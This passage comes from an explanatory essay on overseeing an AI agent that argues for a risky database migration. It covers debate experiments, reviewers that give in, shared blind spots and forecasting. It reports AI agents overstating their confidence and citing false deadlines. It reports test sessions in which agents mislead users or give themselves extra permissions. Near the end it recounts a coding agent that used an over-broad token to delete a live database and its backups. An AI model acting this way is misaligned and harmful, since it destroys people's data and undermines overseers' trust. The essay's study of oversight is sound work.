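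The judge's request for accuracy may also work better if it comes before the evidence. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models behave the same way, but putting the request for an accurate estimate at the top of the file takes no extra work.

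## Using opponents and second reviewers

Twenty runs of the same model may all overlook the billing program. An opponent, a person or second AI system that argues against the plan, can raise points the advocate left out. If the judge can verify such a point, the advocate has to answer it or lose the argument.

In the earlier example, a single draft convinced the head of operations with probability 0.6 if the plan would work and 0.2 if it would fail, so a plan with a convincing memo had an 87.5% chance of success. Suppose an opponent with the same files defeats 60% of the convincing memos for plans that would fail, and none for plans that would work. A memo for a plan that would fail then convinces the head of operations and survives the opponent with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, while the probability for a plan that would work stays at 0.6. The likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 7.5, and a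 plan whose memo survives has a 94.6% chance of success, just above the break-even probability of 93.75%.

If the opponent also defeated 60% of the convincing memos for good plans, the two probabilities would be 0.24 and 0.08, and their ratio would again be 3. The company would approve fewer plans without choosing them any better. An opponent is useful only if it defeats cases for bad plans more often than cases for good ones.

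### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't judge directly. It has five parts:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true things.
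5. Only one system can win, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

In one example, two AI systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one side predicts that no further reply would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to its end, rather than compare every fact about Alaska and Bali.

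The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

Computing theory gives some support for this hope. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One of their examples, about counting prime numbers, carries over to the migration. Suppose the agent states the total balance of 1,048,576 customer accounts in the new database, and the opponent says the total is wrong. The agent must then state a total for each half of the accounts. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They split that half in the same way and keep going until,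 after 20 halvings, a single account is left and the judge looks it up.

A forecast is harder to settle by debate. If the agent's 95% estimate rests on several weak pieces of evidence, refuting one of them doesn't refute the forecast. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the advocate has overstated that confidence.

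"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment without language. A program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Accuracy was 74.4% when the liar could change its digit during the game, which is another reason to have an agent commit to specific claims before anyone challenges them.

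### The early experiments

Later researchers tested debate by letting the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed were genuine, and chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

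In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, as debaters, advisers and judges. They also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters, with both people and models as judges.

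| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Correct with lone adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 probably gained nothing from debate because it was bad at both roles. It quoted little useful evidence, and when it argued for the wrong answer as a lone adviser, it lied so clumsily that it fooled judges only 13% of the time. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time.

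Judges also made different mistakes with a lone adviser than in debates. When the adviser was human, 52% of human judges' errors came from failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. A debate opponent can supply that evidence without being asked. In human debates, 46% of judges' errors involved an honest debater who missed important evidence, and in a third of the cases the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. A head of operations who changes their mind during a debate should therefore let the other side reply once more.

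Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill, partly by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. When a lone adviser's arguments were selected this way, model judges became less accurate, which demonstrates the ten-draft problem experimentally. But more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the debaters improved more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one.

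Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results hold more widely, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and science questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the same model or weaker ones judged. Debate beat the lone adviser on every task. Because the adviser was wrong half the time and so easy to beat, they also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. In that comparison, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

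In a variation closer to the migration, the researchers looked at cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions about a text, that answer was right 88% of the time. A lone advocate convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent led judges to reject somewhat more right answers and many more wrong ones.

That would be a good trade for the migration. A failed move costs fifteen times what a successful one saves, so an opponent that stops one bad plan is worth having even if it also stops fourteen good ones. But few people who use AI advice have an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the person deciding whether to accept an AI system's answer is often dealing with a single model, as in the lone-adviser experiments.

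### What debate needs in order to work

Debaters need evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. In the migration, rehearsal logs can serve as quotations if an engineer takes them directly from the system. The judge can't rely on the agents' own descriptions of logs that nobody else has opened.

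The judge must also be able to follow the dispute. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debates about hidden texts. On the other questions, it did worse with debate than alone, while GPT-3.5 gained a little. A manager who has never worked with databases might be more like Gemma 7B than GPT-3.5 when judging an argument about how two database systems lock their records.

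Debate has also worked better when the judge lacks information than when the judge lacks skill. A debater can quote a fact the judge is missing, but the judge may still lack the training needed to see why it matters. For example, one line from a log can settle whether a billing program reads from the old database. Judging whether a particular copying method is safe under heavy traffic depends more on skill, and the evidence that debate helps with such questions is weak.

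A judge who can read the source should usually do so. Every model that Kenton and colleagues tested as a judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the text itself. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from one- or two-round debates between people. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), those judges could see the story for a limited time, so they depended less on the debaters.

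In *CRAwDAD* (2026), Vamosi and Forkert had two reasoning models, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 questions about cause and effect. One model answered and the other criticised the answer, for up to four rounds, with no judge. The debates raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, they corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

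But the models agreed in the end on all but 148 questions, and more than 10% of the final answers were wrong, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer to roughly one question in ten. Qwen3 wrote long, direct rebuttals that would look convincing to a non-expert even when they were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 often replied in a few words, which probably made it less persuasive when it had the right answer. If the company's advocate argues like Qwen3 and its opponent like DeepSeek-R1, the opponent's silence on a point is poor evidence that the point is sound.

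### Reviewers that give in

A company can also use a model as a reviewer to read the case and give a verdict. The model costs little to run and doesn't tire, but it may yield to an advocate that sounds sure. Vamosi and Forkert found that both of their models were more likely to change their answers when the opponent stated higher confidence. The confident arguments may have been better, or the models may have reacted to the confidence number itself. The prompt had also told the first speaker to be confident, and the models were generally about as confident when wrong as when right.

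Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the manner of a challenge from its content. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where another model had given a different answer. They then challenged the first model either casually, saying only that the answer "should be" the other option, or formally, asking it to assess either the other model's full reasoning or just that model's answer. In a separate test, they showed the model both answers side by side and asked it to choose the more accurate one.

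| Challenge | Switched when the challenge was right | Switched when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual assertion, no reasons | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 points |
| Formal, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 points |
| Formal, answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 points |
| Both answers side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 points |

The casual assertion changed the most answers but gave the judge little information about whether the challenge was right. A switch was only 1.2 times as likely to follow a right challenge as a wrong one. The ratio was 1.8 when the answers were shown side by side and 1.9 for the formal challenge without reasons, but models kept more than two-thirds of their wrong answers under that formal challenge. Side-by-side comparison corrected the most errors on balance, although one of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, gave in more often in that format than to a formal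 challenge with full reasoning.

These were exam questions, and a user made the challenge, so an advocate may influence a reviewer less or more than the user did. Letting the migration agent chat with its reviewer would still be unwise. If the reviewer objects that nobody has tested billing and the agent replies "Billing should be fine", the reviewer may drop a correct objection without any evidence against it. The head of operations can ask the reviewer to write down its objections first, then give a new instance the objections and the agent's written replies to compare.

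The order of the documents may matter too. Khan and colleagues found that model judges had strong biases towards the first or second position, so they ran each judgment twice, reversing the debaters' order the second time. Kenton and colleagues also found such biases, but randomising the order was enough in their tests.

#### When reviewer and advocate are both Claude

A reviewer might also go easy on an advocate from the same developer. Anthropic tested its own models for this because it uses Claude to review records of other Claude models' behaviour. The reviewing model scored how safely an agent had behaved in invented sessions. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The researchers told the reviewer either that Claude had produced the session or that another company's model had. A small Claude model that was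 not being tested had produced them all, so any difference in scores came from what the reviewer had been told.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored sessions labelled as Claude's more leniently, especially when reminded that it was Claude itself. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured the Claude label in three of the four versions of the test. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview favoured it by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

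This suggests that reviewers, at least the larger models, don't favor a session because of the name on it. The sessions were the same under both labels, so the result doesn't show whether a reviewer prefers reasoning that resembles its own. Even a completely impartial reviewer could miss the billing program for the same reason the advocate did.

### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 70% of the flaws that would make a migration fail. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3³ = 2.7%, so together they catch 97.3%.

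Now suppose a quarter of these flaws fall in a blind spot that all three reviewers share, perhaps because none of them knows about programs missing from the company's official list. Each reviewer still catches 70% of all flaws, so each must catch 0.70/0.75 = 93.3% of the flaws outside the blind spot. Together they catch

0.75 × (1 − 0.067³) ≈ 75%.

The second and third reviewers have added only five points between them, and a hundred more would add almost nothing.

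To see what this does to the decision, take the 70% base rate and assume that every plan that would fail has one such flaw and that reviewers never object to a good plan. A clean report then means the following:

| Reviewers who found nothing | Flaws they would miss | Chance the plan will work | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 88.6% | −$329,000 |
| Three, independent | 2.7% | 98.9% | +$327,000 |
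| Three, shared blind spot | 25% | 90.3% | −$220,000 |

The reports look identical in the last two cases, but the company should approve the plan in one and refuse it in the other. The plan reaches the break-even probability only if the reviewers together miss no more than about 15.6% of fatal flaws. If their shared blind spot is larger than that, adding more reviewers cannot bring the plan to break-even.

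A weaker reviewer with different blind spots can help more than another strong one of the same kind. Suppose someone from the billing department catches only half the flaws, but is just as likely to catch one inside the models' blind spot as outside it. Adding this person to the three reviewers halves the share of missed flaws to 12.5%. If none of the four then finds a flaw, the plan has a 94.9% chance of success and is worth about $74,000.

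Two models from different companies may be less alike than two copies of one model. Vamosi and Forkert chose different models for this reason, and they warn that debaters built on the same model may share biases. But different models may still make the same errors, because their developers train on much of the same public text and all the reviewers may receive the same incomplete file.

The company can measure some of this by planting 40 known flaws in old migration plans and counting how many all three reviewers miss. Independent reviewers who each catch 70% would together miss about one, while reviewers with the blind spot described here would miss about ten. The test covers only the kinds of flaws somebody thought to plant, so a good result may make the reviewers look more independent than they are.

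More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 10% of good plans and the errors are independent, 27% of good plans will draw an objection from at least one of the three. Someone therefore has to check what the reviewers report. A rule that any objection stops the plan would reject many good migrations, and a majority vote could overrule the one reviewer who noticed the billing program.

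### Devil's advocates, dissenters and premortems

The opponent in most debate experiments is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a position, whereas a sincere dissenter argues against a plan because they think it will fail. The judge should take this difference into account when reading their memos, even if they write the same memo.

A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves a 70% chance of success unchanged. Only what the judge can verify in its objections should change the figure. Suppose an experienced engineer, free to take either side, opposes 60% of the plans that would fail and 20% of those that would work. The engineer's opposition lowers the chance of success from 70% to 44% before anyone has examined the reasons, and the engineer's support raises it to 82%.

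Experiments with people give some support to both methods. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that groups tended to decide better after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted better thinking than a devil's advocate did. One plausible reason is that people can dismiss objections from someone who is only playing a part.

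The comparison is less clear for AI systems. In the quiz experiments, people argued badly for answers they had rejected. Models may not have that difficulty, which would make them better devil's advocates. But Vamosi and Forkert cite a 2025 finding that models may become less accurate when they have to defend an assigned position, and they let their own models change sides. The debate format that Irving and colleagues designed also lets both systems argue for the same answer. To get something close to sincere dissent, the head of operations can pick a rerun that read only the facts and recommended waiting, and ask that instance to make its case. Nobody told it which side to take, though it still shares the advocate's blind spots.

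People can run a premortem without an opponent. They imagine that it is Monday, the migration has failed, and they have to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, argued that it makes doubts easier to voice because finding problems is now the task, so it no longer looks disloyal.

The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely happened than when told it was only possible, but more reasons are not necessarily better ones. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than several other kinds of critique did. That would help an overconfident team, but it could lead a well-calibrated one to turn down a good plan.

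A language model can write a believable premortem for a sound plan as easily as for a bad one, so the head of operations shouldn't lower the 95% because the story is vivid. The premortem is useful because an engineer can look into the possible causes in it before Friday. People who will live with the result should write their own version before they read the model's, because a billing clerk asked to explain a bad Monday will probably start with the invoices.

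## Deciding on the plan when doubt remains

By Friday afternoon, the reviewers have found no fatal flaw, the reruns have given conflicting results, and the agent still claims 95% confidence. The head of operations has to approve or refuse the migration without knowing whether the case for it is sound. The decision depends on the plan's chance of success, which someone judging the plan can estimate without relying heavily on the agent's argument.

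### Starting from comparable plans

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. They carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody used it.

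Fox's estimate had been about as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew how other teams had done, but he didn't connect this with his forecast until someone asked. An AI agent may likewise have read about hundreds of failed migrations in training and still base its 95% estimate only on the steps of this one.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on a plan's own details the inside view, and one based on the results of comparable cases the outside view. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and adjusting it for what is known about the case. He admits that the close match between the outside-view forecast and the outcome in his own story was a fluke.

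Large construction projects provide better evidence. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. If the forecasters had merely lacked good data, their overestimates and underestimates would have roughly cancelled out. Flyvbjerg attributes the bias to optimism and to deliberate misrepresentation by people who wanted their projects approved.

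His remedy, reference class forecasting, is to find a group of similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. Because it relies on past results instead of the planner's account, it corrects for both optimism and lying. The method therefore suits a judge who can't tell whether the agent is careless, partisan or deceptive.

The estimate for the migration therefore starts at 70%, the share of comparable migrations that succeed. The agent may have good reasons for a higher figure, but it needs to give them. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) would accept a departure from the outside view only on "very robust, reliable and clear evidence".

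### Choosing the comparison

The base rate depends on which migrations count as comparable. Suppose the agent points out that the company's last three moves all worked. If the true success rate is 70%, three moves in a row will succeed 34% of the time, so this record is weak evidence of a higher rate. An industry survey that lists 40 similar migrations, 28 of them successful, is more useful. Its 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to 84%. Even this wide range is entirely below the break-even rate of 93.75%.

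The agent might also say that nothing is comparable because this migration is unique, as people often say about their projects. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate on a ten-point scale how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger. The researchers found no significant link with delays or lower benefits, though they had less data on these.

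*The Uniqueness Trap* reports that all 59 projects that managers had rated seven or higher for uniqueness had a similar predecessor in the same organisation or industry. One project, rated ten, was to install a standard software package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places. Its manager considered it unique because it was the first installation in the Czech Republic.

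Flyvbjerg and his colleagues conclude that believing a project to be unique causes overruns. But the managers gave their ratings after their projects ended, and some may have called a project unique to excuse its overrun. The finding about precedents doesn't have this weakness. A plan also doesn't have to match its predecessors in every detail. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that rail projects with unique features are still statistically alike, because they are very likely to overrun their budgets and attract fewer passengers than forecast.

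A judge can also misuse the outside view by picking a group of cases that gives the desired answer. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* uses the term "reference class tennis" for a dispute in which each side proposes its own group. The essay accepts the outside view when the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, as with a student who always plans to finish homework ten days early and always finishes one day early. It objects to using a loose analogy in the same way and then refusing to hear further arguments.

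The judge can guard against this by having an engineer choose the comparison group before anyone looks up its success rate. The engineer should also check what counted as success, because some of the 28 successful migrations may have needed the fallback that this plan leaves out. If so, 70% is too high for this plan.

If there really is no close precedent, an easier kind of project can set a limit on how optimistic to be. When a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear power plants, which no other country had done on that scale, he proposed using the cost risks of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum. The company could similarly use the success rate of much smaller migrations as a maximum. If that rate is only 85%, which is already too low, this migration is unlikely to do better.

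Past projects also show how much a failure can cost. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and those projects overrun by 447% on average. Suppose nine in ten failed migrations cost $6 million and the tenth costs $30 million. The average loss is then $8.4 million and the break-even probability of success rises to 95.5%, so the company should refuse even if the agent's 95% estimate is right.

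### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

The agent's 95% is the chance of success *if its case is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every risk estimate has this condition attached, because an argument can't fully account for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. To get the overall chance, the judge has to include both possibilities:

P(success) = P(sound) × P(success if sound) + P(unsound) × P(success if unsound).

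Suppose the head of operations thinks there is an 80% chance that the case is sound. An unsound case doesn't mean that the migration will fail. It means that the agent's reasons are no guide, so the judge goes back to the base rate of 70%. The chance of success is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%.

At 90%, the plan loses $240,000 on average. To reach break-even, the judge would have to be 95% sure that the case is sound.

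The head of operations can break down the 80% judgment using the three parts of an argument that Ord and colleagues separate: its theory, its model of the particular situation, and its calculations. The head of operations might be 98% sure that the agent understands databases, 85% sure that its picture of this company's systems is adequate, and 96% sure that its arithmetic is right. Multiplying these gives about 80%. Most of the doubt is about the company's systems, which might include a forgotten billing program.

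A similar omission affected an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons, but the actual explosion was fifteen megatons.

Assuming a one-in-five chance that the case is faulty is probably not too harsh for current AI agents, though the evidence is indirect. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.1 agents were more confident than their success rates justified on all five benchmarks. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling the assessing agent to look for bugs, so a reviewer should probably search for faults before estimating the chance that the case is sound.

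Ord and colleagues developed the method for far smaller risks. One safety study of a particle collider put the annual chance of a certain planet-destroying accident below two in a billion, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, vastly larger than the risk the study calculated. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument.

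They add that the correction matters much less for ordinary risks, because a small chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate that is already moderately high. It matters for the migration because the chance of a flaw is large and the plan's margin is small. Allowing for the chance that the case is faulty raises the estimated chance of failure from 5% to 10%, above the 6.25% the company can tolerate.

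A second argument can reduce the doubt. Suppose a consultant who hasn't read the memo also arrives at 95%, using independent reasoning that is 80% likely to be sound. The chance that both arguments are faulty is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the chance of success rises to 94% and the plan is worth $16,000. But the plan falls below break-even again once the chance that both are faulty exceeds 5%, as it easily could if the consultant used the agent's incomplete list of programs.

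### Paying for a trial

The head of operations could instead spend $30,000 on a trial migration of a full copy of the database. Suppose such a trial flags 80% of migrations that would fail and 5% of those that would work. The company will go ahead only if the trial finds no problem.

Take 1,000 plans with a 90% chance of success:

1. Of the 900 that would work, the trial passes 95%, or 855.
2. Of the 100 that would fail, it passes 20%, or 20.
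3. The company goes ahead with these 875 plans, of which 855 succeed. A pass therefore raises the chance of success to 855/875, or 97.7%.
4. The successes save $342 million, the failures cost $120 million, and the trials cost $30 million. The company gains $192 million, or $192,000 per plan.

Without the trial, the best choice at 90% was to refuse and gain nothing. A flagged plan has only a 36% chance of success, so the company should drop it or repair the fault and test again.

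The trial also makes it less important to choose the right starting figure. The table includes the agent's track record of 85% and the 83.3% from multiplying the probabilities for its six steps.

| Starting chance of success | Value of going ahead without a trial | Value of going ahead only after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −$1,520,000 | −$124,000 |
| 83.3% | −$669,000 | +$86,000 |
| 85% | −$560,000 | +$113,000 |
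| 90% | −$240,000 | +$192,000 |
| 95% | +$80,000 | +$271,000 |

The trial is the best option for any starting figure between about 78% and 99%, so a judge at 85% and an agent at 95% can disagree about the memo and still agree to run the trial. Even at 95%, the trial more than triples the value of the plan, so the agent would need a reason other than confidence to oppose it. But a judge who is unmoved by the agent's case and stays at 70% should refuse the plan without running a trial, because a pass would raise the chance only to 91.7%.

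These results depend on how well the trial imitates the real move. A copy that nobody is using may run well without showing what happens when billing and sales staff use the new database at once. If the trial caught only 40% of bad migrations, a pass would raise the chance of success from 90% to 93.4%, just short of break-even. With a starting chance of 90%, the trial has to catch at least 48% of bad migrations to be worth running. An engineer can estimate the catch rate by planting known faults in the copy, and should design the trial without the agent's help.

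### What a delay costs

The agent may object that there is no time for a trial. A judge can estimate what the delay would cost. If the company would save the $400,000 over a year, waiting a week costs about $7,700, far less than the trial gains.

Other costs of waiting may be higher, but skipping the trial is justified only if missing this weekend would cost more than the trial adds to the plan's value. The trial adds $191,000 at the agent's estimate of 95%. At 90% it adds $432,000, because the plan gains $192,000 with the trial and loses $240,000 without it.

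A deadline is real if the company will lose something specific by missing it and can't cheaply buy more time. The instruction the agent was given to finish this quarter doesn't qualify, since whoever gave it can change it. The end of the vendor's support on Sunday might, but a database usually keeps working after support ends, and the vendor may sell an extension. If the extension costs $50,000, that is the cost of delaying, however urgent the agent's messages sound.

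Some deadlines do change the answer. Suppose the old database will shut down on Sunday, and the company will lose $1 million if it hasn't moved its records by then. Refusing to move them loses $1 million, while moving them at a 90% chance of success loses $240,000 on average, so the company should move them. The deadline lowers the break-even chance of success from 93.75% to 78.1%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that, in risk management generally, people have to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one option among others.

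A false deadline can therefore do as much damage as an inflated 95%. If there is no time for a trial, a judge who thinks the shutdown is more than 24% likely to be real should approve the move at 90%, because refusing would lose more than $240,000 on average. The head of operations should phone the vendor before doing this calculation.

### The cost of refusing good plans

A judge who has learned to distrust energetic advocates may start refusing every bold plan. That avoids failed migrations, but it also rules out plans whose benefits would justify the risk.

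At a 90% chance of success, an untested plan that risks $6 million is worth taking if its benefit G satisfies

0.9G > 0.1 × $6 million, or G > $667,000.

This migration saves only $400,000, so the company should refuse it unless it has been tested. A migration with the same risk that saved $2 million would be worth $1.2 million on average, so refusing it would be a mistake. A trial would raise that value to $1.56 million. The trial stops being worthwhile only when the benefit reaches about $10 million, because the company then loses as much by rejecting good plans that the trial wrongly flags as it saves by avoiding bad ones.

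Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that treating each decision as unique makes people too optimistic in their forecasts, because they ignore how similar plans turned out. It also makes them too cautious in their choices, because they ignore that risks tend to even out over many decisions.

Suppose an agent proposes 50 small projects, each with an even chance of gaining $40,000 or losing $20,000. A manager who looks at them one at a time might refuse them all, because each is as likely to lose money as to make it. If the projects are independent, approving all 50 gains $500,000 on average, with less than a 1% chance of an overall loss. But if the same overconfident agent planned them all, one mistaken assumption could make many of them fail together.

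High stakes can also become an excuse for refusing everything, since anyone can imagine a remote disaster. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A judge who refuses a plan because of some remote danger should likewise be able to explain why that danger is more likely if the plan goes ahead than if it doesn't.

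### Losses that the company cannot undo

Suppose the company has only $5 million in reserves, so a failed migration would bankrupt it. Even after a successful trial, one in 44 such migrations fails. If the owners will accept at most a one-in-100 chance of bankruptcy, they should still refuse, although the plan is then worth about $254,000 on average.

Running the trial again may not help much. A second, fully independent trial would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.5%, but two trials on the same idle copy will miss the same faults. Past projects are also a limited guide. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view, which relies on them, may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

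A trial on a copy is safe only if the agent cannot reach the original. Otherwise, the trial can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at the software company PocketOS was working in a staging environment, a separate system for testing changes. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent hit a credentials problem, found an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required, and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the company's live database and its backups, and the most recent surviving restore point was months old. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of them could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

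When no trial resembles the real migration closely enough, the company can try to reduce the loss from a failure. Suppose that keeping the old database ready to take over, which the agent dismissed as wasted effort, costs $100,000 and cuts the loss from a failed migration to $1 million. Including that cost, a success gains $300,000 and a failure loses $1.1 million, so the break-even chance of success falls to 78.6%. At a 90% chance of success, the plan has an expected value of $160,000 without any trial.
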